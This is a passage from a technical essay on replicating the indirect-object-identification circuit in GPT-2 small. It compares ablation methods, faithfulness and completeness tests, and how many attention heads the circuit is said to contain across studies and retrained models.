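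Li and Janson then searched for circuits by training a mask over the model's edges. With circuits of 1,000 edges, optimal ablation gave a loss 32% lower than matched replacement, 62% lower than mean ablation and 88% lower than resampling. The published circuit also looked much better under optimal ablation, where the best circuit of the same size had a loss only 29% lower. With the other methods, the search found smaller circuits whose loss was 84–85% lower than the published circuit's.

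They take the last result as further evidence for their method, since careful manual work should have found the important components. The result is partly circular as evidence that the manual circuit is good, because a metric can't independently confirm the quality of a circuit that was used to support it.

Optimal ablation can also be expected to give generous scores, because training chooses the constants to make the remaining parts work as well as possible, and when many components are ablated at once, the constants can adjust to one another. They can't encode which name is right on a given prompt, but they can supply everything that is the same on all IOI prompts, including the expectation of a name, and perhaps offset some problems that the other ablations cause. The scores are therefore a good estimate of what the circuit could do with ideal support, but weaker evidence of what the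 heads do in GPT-2 small as trained, where no component outputs these constants. They also can't be compared with the 87%, because KL divergence covers the whole vocabulary.

### Later work on replacement values

Researchers haven't settled on one replacement value, and several newer studies report results with more than one. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) uses zero ablation for its main experiments and repeats them with mean ablation, on the grounds that zero is an arbitrary value to the model. *Beyond Transfer Accuracy* (2026), a study of low-resource languages, uses mean ablation for its main experiments and repeats them with zero ablation, and finds that faithfulness varies more with zeros. On Llama-3B, one set of heads scored high when everything else was set to zero, yet removing those heads from the full model did much less harm than removing the proposed circuit. The study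 attributes such results to redundancy or to the removal of other heads that had been interfering.

Gong and colleagues repeated their ranking of the IOI backup heads with four replacement values. The table gives how often a published backup head ranked above another head:

| Ranking method | Range over zero, mean, resampled and Gaussian replacements |
|---|---|
| Ablate each head alone | 60–75% |
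| Ablate each head with the name movers already removed | 94–97% |

When heads were ablated one at a time, replacing them with zeros gave the worst ranking and replacing them with averages gave the best. Once the name movers were ablated, the replacement value hardly mattered. So, at least for finding backup heads, ablating the right combination of heads matters more than choosing the right replacement value. The averages in this study come from 96 IOI prompts with all positions pooled, which makes them a cruder reference than the ABC averages for each template.

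*Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025) defends mean ablation as a practical compromise. It acknowledges that averages can put the model in states it never normally reaches and can remove variation the model needs. In its early experiments, even one part of causal scrubbing was much harder to satisfy than mean ablation, which is consistent with the drop from 87% to 50% on IOI. The paper still argues that the loss of rigour is acceptable and that mean ablation yields much more complete circuits than activation patching does.

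A commenter on the LessWrong post *Weight sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful* argues that in a large network, a search can produce almost any score with very few nodes by ablating sets of important components whose effects cancel. The commenter suggests ablating components at random or in part, so that the circuit can't depend on one exact combination. This is a bigger worry for circuits that an algorithm optimised for the score, including Li and Janson's, than for the one Wang and colleagues traced by hand. But the hand-traced circuit can have the same problem, since its 13-head version comes closer to the full model without the heads that oppose the answer.

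Other studies have changed what they compare the score with. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) subtracts the score of an empty circuit, in which everything is ablated:

faithfulness = (m(C) − m(∅)) / (m(M) − m(∅))

Here m is the chosen metric, M the full model, C the circuit and ∅ the empty circuit. Subtracting m(∅) matters a lot when an ablated model can score well by chance, as with the 33% on the three sports. It should matter little on IOI, because a model with every head set to its ABC average has no information about which name is repeated, so its average logit difference should be close to zero. Even if that difference were 0.3, the published score would only fall from 87% to (3.10 − 0.3) / (3.56 − 0.3) = 86%.

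*Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) compares each of its 75 circuits with 100 random sets of edges of the same size, and every circuit outperforms all of its random sets. Replicators could run the same comparison on the IOI circuit, using random sets of 26 heads, to see how much of the 87% comes from choosing these particular heads. However, almost any set without a name mover or backup name mover would probably score near zero, so outperforming the random sets would be easy.

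## How many heads belong to the circuit

Researchers have identified IOI circuits of 28, 26, 13 and 3 heads in GPT-2 small. Much of the disagreement comes from what they required the heads to do, and some comes from cut-offs that could easily have been higher or lower. A faithfulness score doesn't determine how many heads to include, because it applies to a list already chosen.

### 26 or 28 heads

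The November 2022 version of *Interpretability in the Wild* gives 26 heads, but its ICLR abstract gives 28. A 2022 workshop abstract also gives 28, in what looks like the same wording, so 28 is probably an older count that stayed on the conference's site. The abstract with 26 heads also no longer describes the task as requiring logical reasoning, which fits a later, more cautious revision.

Both abstracts report seven classes of heads, so the revision didn't simply drop a class. Neither abstract lists the heads, so the two counts aren't enough to identify what changed. Replacing backup head 11.3 with 9.0, as mentioned in TransformerLens, can't fully explain the different counts because it leaves the total the same. The 26-head version already includes 9.0 and omits 11.3.

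If the count changed in only one place, my best guess is the backup class, because the researchers themselves described its 2% cut-off as arbitrary.

A replicator who finds that head 11.3 helps after the name movers are removed has probably not made a mistake, because one version of the list of circuit heads included it.

### The minimality test

Wang and colleagues required every head on the list to pass a minimality test, which checks that the circuit contains nothing irrelevant. The score of a head v is

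minimality = |F(C \ (K ∪ {v})) − F(C \ K)|

Here F is the average logit difference, C is the circuit, K is a set of other heads in the circuit, and the backslash means "without". The researchers remove K, then measure how much also removing v changes the logit difference. A head passes if this change is large for some choice of K. For every head, the change reached at least 1% of the full model's logit difference, or about 0.036.

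Removing other heads first gives redundant heads a chance to show an effect. With the name movers already gone, removing head 10.10 lowers the logit difference from 2.11 to 1.88. The score is 0.23, or 6% of 3.56. The table gives the scores of all 26 heads as percentages of 3.56:

| Class | Minimality scores |
|---|---|
| Duplicate token | 0.1: 37%; 0.10: 30%; 3.0: 13% |
| Induction | 5.5: 32%; 5.9: 21%; 6.9: 14%; 5.8: 7% |
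| Previous token | 4.11: 27%; 2.2: 12% |
| Negative name mover | 10.7: 26%; 11.10: 22% |
| S-inhibition | 8.10: 22%; 7.9: 19%; 8.6: 17%; 7.3: 5% |
| Name mover | 9.9: 10%; 10.0: 10%; 9.6: 6% |
| Backup name mover | 11.2: 12%; 10.6: 6%; 10.10: 6%; 10.2: 4%; 9.7: 4%; 10.1: 3%; 9.0: 1%; 11.9: 1% |

These scores don't rank the heads by importance, because each depends on a different K. Head 0.10, a weak member of its class, scores three times as high as head 9.9. Head 0.10 was tested with the other two duplicate token heads removed, which left the circuit little else to detect the repetition with, while 9.9 was tested with every other head in place.

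The test is also easy to pass. Each head has 25 companions in the circuit, which gives more than 33 million possible choices of K, and the head needs to pass with only one. The score ignores the direction of the change, so heads that harm the answer pass too. Heads 9.0 and 11.9 barely pass. Removing either lowers the logit difference from 0.45 to 0.41, and because these figures are rounded, the true change could be anywhere from 0.03 to 0.05.

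The minimality test also does not cover heads outside the list. A replicator could add head 11.3 to the circuit and score it the same way. If 11.3 also reached 1%, minimality would not justify including 9.0 and leaving out 11.3.

### The 13-head circuit and completeness

The 13-head circuit that Wang and colleagues call naive leaves out the backup and negative heads. It comes closer to the full model's logit difference than the 26-head circuit does, so a replicator judging by faithfulness alone would choose the smaller circuit.

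The argument for the longer list comes from a different requirement, completeness. Suppose a model contains two identical circuits and gives the right answer if either one works. A researcher who finds only one of them has a perfectly faithful circuit. But if the researcher removes that circuit's heads from the full model, the model still answers correctly, while the proposed circuit has nothing left. Wang and colleagues therefore compare the circuit and the model after removing the same heads K from both:

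incompleteness = |F(C \ K) − F(M \ K)|

When the same set of heads K is removed from the circuit and the full model, the gap between their logit differences should stay small for every K within the circuit. For example, removing the name movers lowers the full model's logit difference by only 5%, but it leaves the naive circuit with no obvious way to copy "Mary", because that circuit has no backup heads. The naive circuit failed this test when the researchers removed randomly chosen heads or whole classes of heads.

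They report that the 26-head circuit did well on both of these tests, but their other figures are less favorable. Removing the name movers leaves the circuit with a logit difference of 2.11 and the full model with about 3.4, a gap of roughly 1.3. Most of that gap existed before the removal, when the circuit's logit difference in that experiment was 2.62 and the model's was 3.56.

A third test built up K one head at a time to make the circuit fail. The gaps reached 3.09, or 87% of the normal logit difference (the match with the 87% faithfulness score is a coincidence). The naive circuit did about as badly. The longer list is therefore more complete for the removals a researcher would think of first, but neither list accounts for everything the model can do.

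The four sets the paper prints for this test mix several classes of head, and Wang and colleagues found them hard to interpret. Each set includes at least one previous token head and at least one induction head. Perhaps other heads in the full model can do the same jobs, in which case the list is missing early heads as well as late ones. Anyone rerunning the search will have to choose between two versions, because the printed algorithm adds the head whose removal most changes the *circuit's* score, whereas the text describes maximising the gap between circuit and model.

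### The published list as an answer key

Researchers use the 26 published heads to evaluate automated methods. They can count how many of these heads a method finds and how many others it includes. With ACDC, for example, a head belongs to the resulting circuit if at least one of its connections passes the threshold, so a lower threshold gives a longer list of heads.

Bian, Niu and colleagues (2025), in *IBCircuit*, search for all the heads at once. They argue that patching treats each component as independent, although a circuit works as a whole. Their method mixes noise into the output of every head:

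ĥ = λh + (1 − λ)ε

Here h is the head's normal output, and ε is random noise with the same mean and variance as the head's outputs over the current batch of prompts. Each head has its own λ between 0 and 1, which is the fraction of its signal it keeps, with noise replacing the rest. Training adjusts all the λs together to keep the model's predictions close to the original model's, as measured by KL divergence, while a penalty pushes the heads towards noise. The heads that keep the most signal form the circuit.

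Bian and colleagues report that on IOI this method finds smaller and more faithful circuits than recent competing methods, for both heads and connections. But it can't determine how many heads the circuit has, because the researcher sets a maximum number of heads, which determines the cut-off on λ. If the maximum is 26, finding 26 heads doesn't confirm the published count.

Because the noise's average comes from IOI prompts, the noise may preserve the information that a name is repeated, as the Redwood team's first averages did. That information would pass through even at a λ of 0. Mixing ABBA and BABA prompts in the batch should reduce the problem, because the position of the repeated name then varies.

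The choice of KL divergence also affects which heads remain in the circuit. Removing the negative name movers makes the model too confident in "Mary", which increases the divergence, so training favors keeping them. It favors the backup heads less, since they add little while the name movers' signal is intact.

A random selection of 26 of the 144 heads would include 4.7 of the published ones on average, so an algorithm that found 20 would do far better than chance. That would show that the algorithm and the researchers picked out similar heads, but both could have missed the same ones. Bian and colleagues chose IOI partly because others had already studied it, and developers who know the expected answer can adjust a method until it produces that answer.

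Disagreement with the published list of heads is just as hard to interpret. An algorithm that returned the naive circuit would find only half of the listed heads, even though that circuit matches the full model's logit difference more closely than the complete list does. Omitting head 9.0 would lower the algorithm's score, although that head's place on the list depends on an arbitrary cut-off. A fairer comparison would use the same prompts, ablation and metric as the original search, and would report results for each class of heads separately.

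### Three heads that are enough to change the answer

The shortest list comes from the transplants in *Same behavior, different mechanism*. The base and donor prompts differ only in the repeated name, and the transplant replaces the heads' outputs only at END. A set S of heads is sufficient at a threshold τ if transplanting it makes the model prefer the donor's answer on more than that share of prompt pairs. The circuit size is

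M_τ = the number of heads in the smallest S whose success rate exceeds τ

At a threshold of 0.9, GPT-2 small needs three heads, 7.9, 8.6 and 8.10, all of which are S-inhibition heads. The only S-inhibition head left out, 7.3, also has the lowest minimality score in its class.

To find the set, the researchers took the 14 heads with the largest individual effects and tested all 16,384 combinations of them on 2,048 prompt pairs. No pair of the model's 144 heads was sufficient, so the set's size of three doesn't depend on which 14 heads they chose.

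The number of heads in the circuit depends on the threshold. The three heads succeed on 90.5% of the pairs, barely enough to pass. The best four of the 14 succeed on 98.2%, and the best five on 99.7%, so a threshold of 95% would require four heads and a threshold of 99% would require five.

A margin this small is hard to reproduce. With 500 prompt pairs, the standard error is about 1.3 percentage points, so a replicator would conclude more than a third of the time that the three heads are *not* sufficient. Trying many sets and reporting the best causes the opposite error, calling an insufficient set sufficient, because some sets do well by luck. When the researchers set thresholds half a percentage point above what any set truly achieved, at least one set still passed 38% of the time in tests on 100 prompts and 16% of the time in tests on 2,000.

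### How three and 26 can both be right

Transplanting the outputs of the three S-inhibition heads can change the answer because the rest of the model is still running. Those outputs already reflect what the early heads computed in the donor run, and the name movers in the base run copy the name.

The 26-head circuit has to work with all the other heads ablated, so it needs heads for every step. If a replicator kept only heads 7.9, 8.6 and 8.10 and replaced every other head's output with its ABC average, the logit difference would probably be close to zero, because no remaining head would detect the repeated name or copy "Mary".

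The two definitions also differ on harmful and backup heads. The longer list includes negative name movers because they affect the normal output, and backup heads because the circuit should behave like the model after damage. The smallest set that changes the answer omits both, since negative name movers aren't needed to change the answer and a transplant causes no damage for backup heads to compensate for. A claim about the number of heads in the circuit therefore needs to specify what the heads must do, which other parts of the model are running, and on what share of prompts the heads must do it.

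### The same task in retrained models

*Same behavior, different mechanism* repeats the test on five models with the architecture of GPT-2 small. Researchers at Stanford trained them on the same data with the same recipe, changing only the random seed. Each chooses the right name on at least 98.9% of prompts. In every one of them, exactly one of the 10,296 possible pairs of heads is sufficient at 0.9:

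| Seed | Sufficient pair | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| 21 | 8.4 and 10.10 | 96.3% |
| 49 | 8.0 and 10.7 | 90.7% |
| 81 | 8.7 and 10.5 | 97.5% |
| 343 | 8.6 and 10.0 | 90.5% |
| 777 | 8.7 and 9.0 | 95.6% |

Heads with the same number can have different roles in these models. Head 10.7 is a negative name mover in OpenAI's GPT-2 small, but in the model trained with seed 49 it contributes to the answer. Head 9.9 therefore may not stand out when someone runs the standard notebook on a retrained model.

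The layers are more consistent. Every pair has one head in layer 8, where GPT-2 small has S-inhibition heads, and one in layer 9 or 10, where it has name movers. Each pair could be an S-inhibition head and a name mover, but a replicator would have to check the heads' attention patterns and copy scores to confirm this.

The seed may not be the only reason that OpenAI's model needs three heads and the Stanford models need two. The Stanford models also scale their attention scores differently in each layer, and they were trained on an open dataset, OpenWebText. Comparing the five Stanford models with one another is fairer. They also differ once the threshold rises to 0.95, when the models with seeds 49 and 343 need three heads and the other three still need two.

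The count can change even within one training run. For seed 21, the researchers tested five checkpoints from 200,000 to 400,000 training steps. At a threshold of 0.95, the circuit size went from two heads to three and back to two, although accuracy stayed between 98.5% and 99.2%. The best pair's success rate ranged only from 93.7% to 96.3% but crossed the threshold twice, so the change in head count reflects a small fluctuation in one measurement rather than a different mechanism.

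*LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale* (2024) found that different heads can take over a function during training while the overall algorithm stays the same, and that the size of the circuit can fluctuate considerably. The algorithms and types of components also tend to recur in models of different sizes. The classes of heads are therefore a better guide to another model's circuit than the heads' index numbers or how many there are.

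### What carries over to larger models

In a preliminary analysis of GPT-2 medium, Wang and colleagues found that only a few heads directly affect the logits on IOI, as in GPT-2 small. Some of these heads don't attend to either name, which they took as a sign of more complex behaviour than in the smaller model. *Circuit Component Reuse Across Tasks in Transformer Language Models* later found a circuit in GPT-2 medium with a single active negative mover, head 19.1. This head is about four-fifths of the way through the model's 24 layers, close to the relative depth of head 10.7 in GPT-2 small. On this partial evidence, the circuit's design carries over to GPT-2 medium better than the number of heads in each class does.

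The transplant test gives small numbers in newer models too. At a threshold of 0.9, *Same behavior, different mechanism* puts the IOI circuit at exactly three heads in SmolLM2 360M, two to four in Granite 3.1 2B (which has 1,280 heads), and two to seven in the 7.6-billion-parameter Qwen2.5. The upper limits come from a search that could have missed smaller sets, so these ranges can't establish whether the number grows with model size. *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale* does find that larger models have larger circuits.

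### Which heads the reruns recover

Three reruns searched all 144 heads of GPT-2 small, so their results can be compared with the published list. The table counts a head as found by Zhang and Nanda if any of their combinations of corruption and metric detected it. For *Same behavior, different mechanism*, the table uses the 14 heads with the largest individual effects. That search covered only the END position and only heads that push towards the donor's answer, so it could not have found the early heads or the negative name movers.

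| Heads | Class | TransformerLens | Zhang and Nanda | *Same behavior, different mechanism* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7.9, 8.6, 8.10 | S-inhibition | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| 9.9 | Name mover | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| 10.7, 11.10 | Negative name mover | Yes | Yes | Outside the search |
| 5.5 | Induction | Yes | Yes | Outside the search |
| 3.0 | Duplicate token | Yes | Yes, with noise | Outside the search |
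| 9.6 | Name mover | Yes | Yes | No |
| 10.0 | Name mover | No | Yes | Yes |
| 7.3 | S-inhibition | Yes | No | Yes |
| 10.10 | Backup name mover | Yes, after ablation | No | Yes |
| 6.9 | Induction | Yes | No | Outside the search |
| 9.7, 10.1, 10.2, 10.6 | Backup name mover | No | No | Yes |
| 0.10 | Duplicate token | No | Only as a harmful head | Outside the search |
| 0.1 | Duplicate token | No | No | Outside the search |
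| 5.8, 5.9 | Induction | No | No | Outside the search |
| 2.2, 4.11 | Previous token | No | No | Outside the search |
| 9.0, 11.2, 11.9 | Backup name mover | No | No | No |

Eleven of the 14 heads in the last search are on the published list, whereas a random 14 would include two or three. The other three (6.1, 9.3 and 9.5) may have only small effects, since the researchers kept the top 14 regardless of effect size, but they are natural candidates for testing whether the published list is missing any heads.
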